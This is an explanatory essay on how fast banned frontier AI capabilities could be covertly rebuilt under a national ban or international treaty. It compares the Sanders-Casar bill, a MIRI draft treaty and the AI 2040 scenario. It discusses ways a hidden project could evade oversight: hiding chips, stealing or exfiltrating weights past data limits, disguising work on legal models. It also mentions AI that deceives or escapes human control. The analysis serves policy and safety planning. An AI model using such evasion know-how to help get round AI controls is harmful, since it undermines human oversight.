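# How quickly could banned AI capabilities be clandestinely rebuilt?

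## What a ban would forbid and what rebuilding would require

A ban, or halt, on frontier AI is a binding national or international rule that stops the development of AI above a stated level. "Frontier" means the most capable systems of the day. Lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom have already put forward bills against superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). A covert project is a hidden effort by a state or private group to build AI that the halt forbids. The value of a halt depends heavily on how long such a project would take, because inspectors have a better chance of finding a secret data center in ten years than in ten weeks.

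Estimates of how quickly banned capabilities could be rebuilt vary widely. In the open market, rivals match a new frontier model within months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Yet one detailed estimate is that a covert project would need more than a decade. Some of the difference comes from working conditions. A company competing openly can buy chips by the tens of thousands, hire its competitors' staff and query the model it is trying to match, while a covert project may be able to do none of this. "Rebuilding" can also mean copying a file, repeating a known recipe or inventing something new, which are very different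 tasks.

### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is a large neural network, in effect a long chain of multiplications and additions whose results depend on stored numbers called weights. Automated training sets these weights, which Scher and colleagues say number in the hundreds of billions to trillions.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and code, and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch, the training program calculates how each weight contributed to the errors and adjusts it slightly to reduce them. After pretraining, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or complete long tasks.

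Post-training turns a pretrained model into a usable system. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, and then on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics or coding tasks with software tests. The model makes many attempts, and the training reinforces whatever led to success. Much of recent models' skill at reasoning and long computer tasks comes from this stage, so a halt that counted only pretraining would miss a major source of capability.

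Before a large training run, developers test their designs on many small models to avoid discovering at full scale that a design doesn't work. They change one thing at a time, such as the layout of the network, the mix of data or the size of the weight adjustments, and extrapolate from the results to larger runs. Together, these trials can use more computing power than the final run. Most ideas fail, so the trials mainly produce knowledge of which few settings work and which many don't. Someone who already has that knowledge can skip most of the trials. The size of the final run is therefore a poor guide to the total work a newcomer would have to do, though it is a much better guide for an experienced developer.

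### What a covert project needs

The ingredients are chips, methods, data and skilled people. A project that gets hold of finished weights can do without much of all four.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A common approximation for pretraining is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

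so a model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training text takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips differ in speed, and analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the computing power of one H100, a data-center chip that the American company Nvidia brought out in 2022. Nvidia's later B200 counts as a little over two. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a large run gets perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate a run of 10²⁵ FLOP occupies 10,000 H100e for about a month, or 1,000 H100e for nine and a half months. Scher and colleagues give the price of sixteen H100s in 2025 as roughly $500,000, which makes the larger cluster cost a little over $300 million before buildings, cabling and electricity. The unit covers arithmetic only. Two clusters with the same H100e can differ a lot in memory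 and in the speed of the links between chips, and a project that scattered its chips over many small sites to hide them would lose on the links.

Methods include the network design, the training procedure and the many settings chosen through experiments. Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power, which is called algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues treat chips and algorithms as the two drivers of current AI, so their treaty would restrict research as well as training runs. Some methods are in published papers, and some are company secrets. Others depend on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and by working with others and that documents do not fully convey. An example is an engineer's ability to tell from the shape of a curve that a training run is about to go wrong.

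Pretraining data is probably the easiest ingredient to find, since much of it comes from the public web and many copies exist. Post-training data is scarcer and includes answers by paid experts and large collections of practice tasks with automatic checks, both of which companies guard. A project with access to a stronger model can make up for part of the shortage through distillation, which means training a model on the stronger one's outputs. Under a halt, the obvious models to distill from would be the best ones still in legal use.

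Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this sort of research. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, likewise counts only thousands of researchers at the frontier today. The number of researchers matters less as AI takes over the work. According to GovAI, the developer Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 percent of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. If a halt leaves such systems in use, a covert project can use them too.

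Weights are the product of the other four ingredients, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold that model with some room to spare. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but for the strongest closed models, a covert project would have to steal the weights or find someone who had kept a copy.

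### What current proposals would forbid

Proposals differ in whether they restrict inputs, training or capabilities. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centers but would not limit what an AI may be able to do. The main limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is on the amount of training, with 10²⁴ FLOP as an example. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, limits both training and capabilities.

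The Act would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, and Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives the Act's two definitions of the term. The first covers any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work. The second covers any system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. An earlier summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold for the first definition, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The change in wording matters for a covert project because matching human performance is a nearer target than exceeding it.

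The Act would also pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained using 10²⁵ or more operations. As Stan describes it, the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The threshold is low by 2026 standards. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that many operations.

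The bill's broadest provision lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first, as Del Schlangen noted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits. Individuals could face up to twenty years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

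Schlangen, who opposes the bill, objected that it would outlaw systems the leading developers already have, since the sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Given that description, this reading of the bill looks right. It also matters for rebuild times, because when a ban on existing traits took effect, the forbidden weights would already be on company servers and thousands of employees would know the recipe. The department would have to ensure that every copy of a one-terabyte file was gone, and nobody knows how to prove that. The ban on superintelligence, by contrast, covers a system that no one is known to have built, so there would be no weights to destroy or recipe to keep secret.

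The bill is not law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass the Congress then sitting. In November Casar spoke of a narrower "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed at recursive self-improvement, which means AI that designs and builds better AI. By the start of December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed legislation to slow advanced AI. Safety experts quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) thought his proposal would still allow dangerous progress. The Sanders-Casar bill would bind only the United States, so foreign developers would not need to hide their work until there were international agreements. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on such agreements.

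### Rebuild time and the four starting points

Rebuild time is the time from the start of a covert project until it has the forbidden capability. If a group starts collecting chips in January 2030 and has a working model in July 2031, its rebuild time is eighteen months, regardless of when the halt began. Rebuild time includes the slow work of finding a building, getting electricity to it and recruiting people who can keep quiet.

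How long all this takes depends above all on what the project has on its first day. Four starting points cover most of the range:

(a) A hidden copy of the weights survives.

(b) The weights are gone, but former insiders know the recipe.

(c) The capability existed before the halt, but the builders have only public knowledge.

(d) Nobody had reached the capability when the halt began.

At (a), the project strictly speaking has nothing to rebuild. It needs chips to run the model and somewhere to put them, but it can skip training.

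At (b) the project has to repeat the full training run, with the chips and data that requires. The insiders let it skip most of the experiments, but they will not remember all of the code, the exact data or the records of earlier runs, because people look these up rather than memorize them.

Builders at (c) face the same training run and must first repeat many of the experiments, including some that failed. They know the capability can be built, so they know persistence will work, and they may be able to start from open-weight models or distill permitted ones.

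At (d), there is no recipe for anyone to remember or steal. More chips and better people improve the odds, but nobody can know in advance how many experiments the project will need. Scher and colleagues add a similar caveat to their discussion of catching up, saying they don't know how much time developers would need to reach superintelligence from today's best models. The record of companies matching each other's existing models cannot show how long that would take.

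Even with the same ban and the same hardware, how quickly a state could rebuild a banned capability depends on what else it starts with and which capability it wants. Suppose a state has hidden 10,000 H100e when a worldwide ban with the Act's list of precursor traits comes into force. If it also has a stolen copy of a model that can automate AI research, it has the forbidden capability as soon as the machines are running. If it has the engineers but not the model, it has to prepare and complete a training run. If it has neither, it must also use some of the chips for experiments. If it wants superintelligence, 10,000 chips might be plenty or far too few.

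A project's starting point depends on what it is trying to build as well as on who is building it. The same group can be at (a) for last year's best model and at (d) for superintelligence, and the old model may help it build superintelligence if that model is good at research. Starting points also change over time. Insiders retire and forget, which moves a project from (b) towards (c), while any research that stays legal gives a project at (c) more to read.

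A related term, breakout time, comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from the plants and material it already has. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more. For AI, breakout time is the rebuild time of an actor that starts with everything the halt still permits, so it gets shorter as the halt permits more. A state might have 50,000 H100e legally running chatbots, engineers who maintain them and a permitted model that writes good code. Its breakout time starts on the day it diverts all of these to a forbidden project. A private group that has to smuggle in its first chip would take longer under the same halt.

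## The view that rebuilding would take months

On the most pessimistic estimates, someone would secretly acquire the banned capability within a few months of a halt, or perhaps a year or two. Some people who hold versions of this view oppose any ban and think it futile, while others fear superintelligence so much that they want the ban to cover research papers as well.

Those who expect rebuilding to take months argue that nobody can take back methods that have spread or model weights that people have already downloaded. Every covert project could therefore start from the best open-weight model available at the time. If governments call the halt late, that model will already be close to the banned capabilities. Somebody may also find a much more efficient way for machines to learn, which would need too few chips for chip controls to catch.

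### What governments cannot take back

The claim about methods is strongest for published ones, which no halt could make engineers forget. *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces the boom in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, to a single paper from 2017.

Companies keep some methods secret, but these leak easily. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, points out that a company can lock its weights on guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal one. The report lists 44 ways an outsider could obtain these methods. The experts consulted for it rated spying through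 people and exploiting staff lapses as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still call the problem "not intractable". Their strictest levels of protection involve isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on where researchers may travel and whom they may talk to. These measures could keep a new secret from spreading, but they can't make published work secret again.

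Enforcers also could not recover every copy of a popular open-weight model, because copies are stored on drives all over the world and nobody keeps a list of them. A covert project could therefore skip pretraining and use its chips for post-training, starting from a model only months behind the best closed ones. Access to the weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

Commenters in the online debate over *AI 2040*, a policy scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2026, disagreed about how much old models could be improved. One warned that new techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerously capable. Another thought that models already in wide use would probably not contribute to a loss of human control, however people combined or configured them. If the first commenter is right, the danger from models already in circulation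 will grow for as long as research continues.

### How much work a late halt leaves

The same scenario provides a good test of the claim that the last stretch would be short. Under Plan A, its recommended course, the United States and China halt the race in early 2030, about a year before an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence. Yet in one branch of the scenario, a covert Chinese project doesn't reach superintelligence until around 2044. One reader asked why the project would need more than ten years to do one year of work, especially since Plan A requires companies to publish their methods and the covert builders could read them all.

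One of the scenario's writers replied that the project would have far fewer chips. By their numbers, the world has around 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research, while the covert project has around 500,000. The project would therefore have to make up a year of work by an industry with 200 times its computing power.

Calendar time is therefore a poor measure of the work that remains. If that work is extra post-training on an existing model, a modest cluster might finish it in weeks. If it is a year of experiments on 100 million chips, a hidden project cannot repeat them quickly, though published results might let it skip many of them. Today's systems already have some of the precursor traits in the Sanders-Casar bill, so no work remains for those.

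### Byrnes's argument about modest hardware

A much more efficient learning method would make the number of hidden chips nearly irrelevant. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, makes the fullest case that such a method exists. He believes LLMs will never become superintelligent and expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning algorithm that nobody has yet found.

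Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random and learns everything from vision to science. The brain's design has to fit in the rather small human genome, and that design changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People then used it to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that LLMs lack it.

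The brain also supplies his hardware estimate. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with the general abilities of a person), Byrnes starts from a calculation by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, by how often each one passes a signal:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 signals per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second

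Byrnes thinks the top of that range is too high and lowers it to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which he treats as a very conservative upper limit on what a human-level AI would need. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, about a twelfth of an H100's speed.

One commenter agreed that 10¹⁴ signals per second was a fair estimate but objected that the brain's activity is sparse and that graphics chips run neural circuits in a fundamentally different way. A card that matches that number might therefore fall well short of the brain. Byrnes's post also mentions a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that puts the requirement orders of magnitude higher.

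Byrnes also estimates what it would take to train such an AI, not just run it. He guesses that something like one gaming card would be enough, with a thousandth of the computing power that developers were using to train LLMs in 2022. If the comparison is GPT-4, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of the example limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in about five weeks. A single gaming card would need more than seven years, so finishing in the couple of weeks he guesses would require either many cards working in parallel or a smaller training run.

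He also thinks that getting from the method's first impressive results to superintelligence would take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years over two years at most. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, in which the same step takes millions of person-years. He argues that LLMs become capable quickly by imitating human text and then run up against the limits of human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Getting it to the level of a skilled person would take most of the effort, and going beyond that would mainly take more training.

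Byrnes expects that once developers know the method, the actors able to train a superintelligence "will probably number in the tens of thousands" and be spread around the world. Knowing the location of every giant data center would help governments only slightly.

This scenario depends on a discovery that Byrnes expects to take time. He loosely guesses that such AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that a covert project starting tomorrow would finish in months. It suggests that a halt could hold for years and then fail quite suddenly after someone posted the right paper online.

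Byrnes argues that such a method could exist even though nobody has found it yet. Some good ideas come late, he says, such as wheels on suitcases, and an answer can be simple and still take a great deal of work to find. He also points out that the Riemann hypothesis had resisted mathematicians despite a million-dollar prize. A commenter was more doubtful, because neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm. The commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method in the next five or ten years. The search might go faster if a halt left running LLMs that could take part in it, though Byrnes expects them to remain research aids on the level of a software library.

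With today's methods, gaming cards are a poor substitute for data-center chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that delays between chips and limited memory make a pool of small chips far less useful than its raw speed suggests. The largest successful training run on scattered computers had reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, so the threat from gaming cards depends almost entirely on someone finding a new method.

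### Drug cartels and hired researchers

Non-state groups could also build banned AI. In an online discussion of the draft treaty, a reader asked how anyone would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building a superintelligence. Cartels have a lot of money and an interest in unusual weapons, and governments have failed to eliminate them. The reader thought that a ban would leave plenty of idle chips for sale and that a surprising number of AI researchers would be ready to work for a cartel. The advantage of being the only builder would also be very tempting.

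Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote the treaty, called this a non-trivial problem. He disputed the part about idle chips because the treaty would let owners keep running today's models on monitored hardware, so there would still be a strong legal market for chips. He compared the rest of the problem to keeping weapons of mass destruction from spreading. Member countries would crack down on chip smuggling, and the few people with the know-how would face pressure from friends and colleagues not to defect, as well as measures like those governments use against terrorist recruitment.

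For today's methods, Scher has the stronger argument. A cartel could afford the chips, but it would also have to smuggle them in, find the electricity and keep its engineers quiet. His reply is much weaker if Byrnes is right, because a cartel would then need only a published paper and a few chips from a shop.

### Is a ban futile, or too narrow?

Some critics conclude that a ban is pointless. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an opinion piece, calls the Future of Life Institute's proposed ban an "ultimately futile" attempt to halt technological progress. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI agents that can fully replace human workers "will inevitably be created" because they will be so useful. In their view, people can choose only whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. The three founded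 Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so the conclusion suits their business. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that technology is not predetermined to that degree and that people can develop some kinds before others.

Even if Barnett and his co-founders are right that the technology is inevitable, it might arrive in three years or in thirty, and a halt could be worth having for the delay.

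Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, criticized the Sanders-Casar bill on other grounds. He said in an ITIF statement (2026) that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does", so the bill would give China an advantage and leave the risks in place. His argument is about China's intentions, not whether anyone can recall knowledge. It would be much weaker if China joined the halt, and the main worry would then be how quickly capabilities could be covertly rebuilt.

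People who fear superintelligence often conclude instead that a ban on large training runs is too narrow. *Why a research ban?* argues that if powerful AI ever became trainable on consumer hardware, controls would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. The supplement therefore favors outlawing the research itself. It concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking and that some might form underground networks, but it estimates that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all corporations, leaving the rest to police and intelligence agencies.

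That figure is a guess. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites an estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and 0.1 percent of them is 70. Seventy scattered people without funding would probably take far longer than the whole field to find a new method, but once they had it, they could do Byrnes's 30 person-years of work in about five months. A research ban could therefore delay the discovery a good deal, but it would add little time afterwards.

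*AI 2040* takes nearly the opposite approach. Its Plan A makes AI research public so that governments can see what each company is doing and no company can profit by hoarding a breakthrough. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company gets early results that might lead to an AI that learns on the job from little data, and governments must decide what to prohibit. A commenter who cited Byrnes objected that researchers would probably find and publish a method that worked on modest hardware. The commenter wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading the knowledge, and pointed to American secrecy rules on radar and nuclear weapons as evidence that such limits can last. Another commenter recalled that the United States tried to control exports of cryptography in the 1990s and failed completely.

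The scenario's writers accept that a new method would go straight to any covert project, but they object that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant raised what seems a harder problem. If American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, as the first commenter proposed, both governments would learn the secret method, and either could run it without the other knowing.

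Byrnes would like superintelligence to come later, but he thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate people who experiment with toy models and post the results online, so he considers discussing it a waste of time. The draft treaty restricts research, though the Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits that it does not yet have a good definition of which research to restrict.

### What would have to be true

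Builders using today's methods could rebuild a banned capability within months only if the best open-weight model at the time of the halt was already close to it, the remaining work was small enough for a hidden cluster, and inspectors had missed enough chips to do that work. Past cases of rivals catching up and counts of unaccounted-for chips give some evidence on whether these conditions hold. They may hold for hacking but not for superintelligence.

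If builders use a new method, it must exist, someone must find it during the halt, and it must spread before governments can contain it. It must also need as little hardware and further research as Byrnes supposes. The brain is decent evidence that such a method is possible, but it doesn't help much in estimating how long people will take to find one. One possible warning would be a system trained on a handful of chips that learned to use language and then did intellectual work that LLMs could not. Chip controls would then probably be about to fail, and by Byrnes's estimate, superintelligence would be at most two years away.

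## The view that it would take more than a decade

The longest detailed estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario in which a hidden Chinese project reaches superintelligence around 2044. Its six authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, as Axios' *First look* reported in July 2026. The estimate describes a covert project working against Plan A, a strict, competently run deal that they don't expect governments to adopt. They put the odds of anything like it at 5 to 20 percent, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

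### The deal behind the estimate

In the scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029 and shut down large-scale AI research for about six months. By early 2030 they have a permanent system in place, which Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of new chips, which is fairly easy because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They find most existing chips by looking for giant data centers and trace the rest through sales records. Nearly all the chips then go to licensed data centers, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work.

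AI development continues in these data centers under a capability limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the best human experts, and around 2040 they allow superintelligence. A covert project would try to exceed the limit before the governments raise it.

Under Plan A, companies must publish nearly all their code and methods but keep their weights secret. The plan relies mainly on more chips to improve AI, because inspectors can guard chips but can't do much about ideas. In Tom Davidson's calculations in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while regulators hold back progress in methods.

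### How many chips the project has

The scenario's supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating.

The median was 1.5 million H100e when the scenario came out. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the writers, gives the median share as roughly 0.5 percent. These figures imply a world stock of about 300 million H100e at the start of the deal, and a hidden stock of 300,000 to a little over 4 million. Alexander treats 1.5 percent as the most China could hide, and reports that even then, superintelligence would be "somewhere north of a decade" away.

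In the branch that ends in 2044, the covert project is beneath a hydroelectric dam and has 500,000 H100e, a third of the writers' median estimate. A project that matched the median would start with three times the hardware, so it should finish before 2044 unless someone found it first.

### Why fewer chips mean slower research

Half a million H100e is still a lot of computing power. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost about $16 billion. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, they could perform 6 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, about 300 times as many as were used to train GPT-4. The project could train a very large model at any time, so its difficulty would be knowing what to train.

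Finding that out takes experiments, which require chips. Once AI does much of the research, chips also limit how many AI researchers the project can run and how fast they work. Some improvements show up only in large models, so a project that can run only small trials will miss them.

Research doesn't slow down in proportion to the missing chips. Davidson cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. Since 10^0.7 is about 5, this amounts to

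research speed ∝ (computing power)^0.7

Davidson uses the estimate to show how dangerous a large stock of chips would be if the deal collapsed. With ten thousand times the computing power by 2040, an intelligence explosion that would have lasted a year could be over in a day. The estimate can also give a rough idea of how slowly a small project would work, by comparing the project's computing power with the half of the world's 200 million H100e that was doing AI research at the start of 2029.

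| Hidden H100e | Basis | Time to do one year of the industry's research |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | Low end of the range | about 58 years |
| 500,000 | The 2044 branch | about 41 years |
| 1.5 million | Median | about 19 years |
| 4.2 million | High end of the range | about 9 years |

Neither Davidson nor the scenario applies the rule to projects this small, so these times show only roughly how large the handicap is. They also assume that the project learns nothing from anyone else. The branch's date of 2044 is much earlier than 41 years would suggest, and published methods presumably account for much of the difference.

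### One year of work

The reader who asked why a year of work should take more than ten also objected that, in the branch, the covert project doesn't match the best human experts until 2043, even though legal AI at that level is by then in everyday use. "Don't they just have to finish the last mile?" the reader asked. The writer who replied mentioned the shortage of chips, and added that AI was improved through chips partly to limit how many new methods could leak.

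The shortage of chips is a better answer than it may seem, because in the missing year AI would take over most of the research and run it on 100 million chips or more. The missing period may also be longer than a year. According to another comment from the project, the deal starts about a year before AI can do all of an AI company's programming, and superintelligence would come some time after that.

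It also explains why legal progress wouldn't let the covert project keep up. Suppose that in 2033 a company trains an expert-level model for a month on one percent of the world's computing power. After a hundredfold increase in the world total, that one percent would be at least 200 million H100e. Even with all the published code, the covert project would need 33 years to repeat the run on its own 500,000 H100e.

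*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also estimates how much of the legal progress a covert project could use. It attributes half of all progress to methods and data and half to computing power spent on training. For methods and data, it takes a leak rate of 67 percent from the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the scenario's supplements. It assumes that 10 percent of weights leak too, and whoever steals weights gets the benefit of the computing power that went into them. The sum is

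0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 0.38

so the covert project can use about 38 percent of the progress. What doesn't leak is largely data, since companies would keep much of their training data secret. The writers call their leak rates very rough and point out that they are not security experts.

They could have chosen more secrecy. The post estimates that covert projects could use only 7 percent if researchers and auditors had to stay inside the data centers and could send almost nothing out. The writers prefer publication because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects, and because outside experts can't check a safety argument they aren't allowed to read.

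### What the reply leaves unanswered

The shortage of chips protects the deal only while methods improve slowly. The transparency plan's main defense is to prevent people from developing new methods. Publication would weaken the incentive to look for them, but Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's writers, has agreed that prevention would depend mostly on regulation.

A commenter on *AI 2040* thought regulators would be bad at slowing progress in AI methods. In the commenter's example, an Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its chatbot more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the data also made the model smarter, but the American regulator is busy with other complaints, and by the time it acts, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique. The commenter doubted that such rules could slow progress in methods by more than half. If that's right,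 a covert project would get at least seven years' worth of normal progress over fourteen years.

A cheat could also use methods that were forbidden to everyone else. Davidson points out that companies in Plan A may research a new method but must then publish it, after which governments decide whether it is too dangerous to use. Published descriptions of dangerous methods would accumulate, and a cheat could adopt all of the methods at once. Davidson suggests favoring methods that work only at very large scale, and designing software to run badly on any hardware except that of the legal data centers. Either would help, but both would require regulators to choose methods partly because they were of little use to others.

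Stolen weights would be worse, because they could let the project skip most of the work of reaching expert level. In the branch, the project takes until 2043 to match top experts and reaches superintelligence about a year later. If it obtained a stolen copy of a legal model with expert-level abilities in the late 2030s, and had enough chips to run it, it could avoid most of the remaining wait.

The transparency plan would limit the data leaving each research center to about one megabyte per second and publish a copy of everything that left. At that speed a one-terabyte model could be copied out in twelve days, so the limit would protect only much larger models. The defense for models of that size or smaller would be the chance that somebody notices weights hidden in the published data.

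The covert team might also get help from legal AI without stealing it. Under the plan, AI that works on AI research must run inside the monitored research centers. But customers may still use models somewhat behind the frontier without anyone keeping a record, though these models refuse dangerous requests. A careful team could probably disguise much of its programming as ordinary work.

A far more efficient method is also possible, and Byrnes expects one. Another commenter compared the median of 1.5 million H100e with an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of one H100. On that estimate, the hidden chips could run more than a million brains' worth of AI. The commenter asked what would stop the project from rediscovering methods that everyone else had agreed to avoid. The writers' usual answer is that methods spread but chips don't, which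 doesn't address a project that already has enough chips.

Other considerations suggest the project would take longer or fail. One commenter thought most data-center chips break after about five years of use, so a project that couldn't replace them might have few left by the 2040s. Ramez Naam, whose criticism appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks returns to AI research diminish too steeply for AI to improve itself rapidly through software alone. If so, AI systems doing research would do less to make up for the project's shortage of chips.

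The AI Futures Project is far from certain about this, and members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force governments to react, at around 20 percent over the first ten years. That figure allows for the chance that neither country makes a serious attempt. If the chance of a serious attempt were 50 percent, and only such an attempt could cause the problem, the risk given an attempt would be 40 percent. "More than a decade" is a reasonable summary of the team's central estimate, but they would not be very surprised if a covert project succeeded sooner.

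### How the estimate depends on when the halt begins

The fourteen-year estimate is for superintelligence, which nobody in the scenario has built when the halt begins, so the project is at starting point (d). The estimate is very weak evidence of how quickly the same project could rebuild something that already existed. With 500,000 H100e, the project could in principle perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, in about fourteen hours.

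A later halt would leave less research to do. If the deal came when the industry was six months from superintelligence instead of a year, then by the same rough rule a project with 1.5 million H100e would need a little over nine years for the remaining research, down from nineteen. It would probably need less, because the project would start with models that were better at research. The world would also have more chips by then, so hiding the same share would give the project more of them.

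One of the writers commented that covert projects become "much more worrying" if the deal begins once AI can already do all the programming. The writer thought the scenario's timing was very good, but that starting earlier would be even better. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, but in July 2026 one of the writers gave a personal median of 2028 or 2029. If AI arrives that early, a system ready in 2030 could come too late for the estimate to apply.

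The estimate would also change during the halt. Alexander notes that chips and methods improve every year, so training that needs a data center the size of a city today might eventually need only the hardware of a university laboratory. He thinks modest measures could slow this progress, but stopping it might take authoritarian measures or a general slowdown in economic progress. A project that began in 2040 would have ten more years of published research than one that began in 2030, and if inspectors had missed any better chips, it could use those too.

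## The view that the terms of the ban decide

The estimate of months is for a ban that leaves people with copies of strong open-weight models, while the estimate of more than a decade is for a ban that puts nearly every chip under the control of two governments. Other writers conclude that a treaty's designers largely determine how long rebuilding takes. Designers can slow a covert project by limiting its access to chips, published methods or existing models, and a strict limit on one can make up for a loose limit on another.

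The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has the fullest set of terms. Under it, the United States and China would jointly lead a technical body that inspects members and adjusts the numbers in the treaty.

### Limits on training

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run in writing. (The accompanying commentary mentions only reporting for these runs, so Scher and colleagues may not have settled how strict to be.) Smaller runs would need no permission. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, which in the draft includes any further training of a model that already existed when the treaty took effect.

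Anyone could still own up to sixteen H100s without registering them, so the time those chips would take to rebuild a banned capability is a fair measure of how quickly an unregistered owner could do it.

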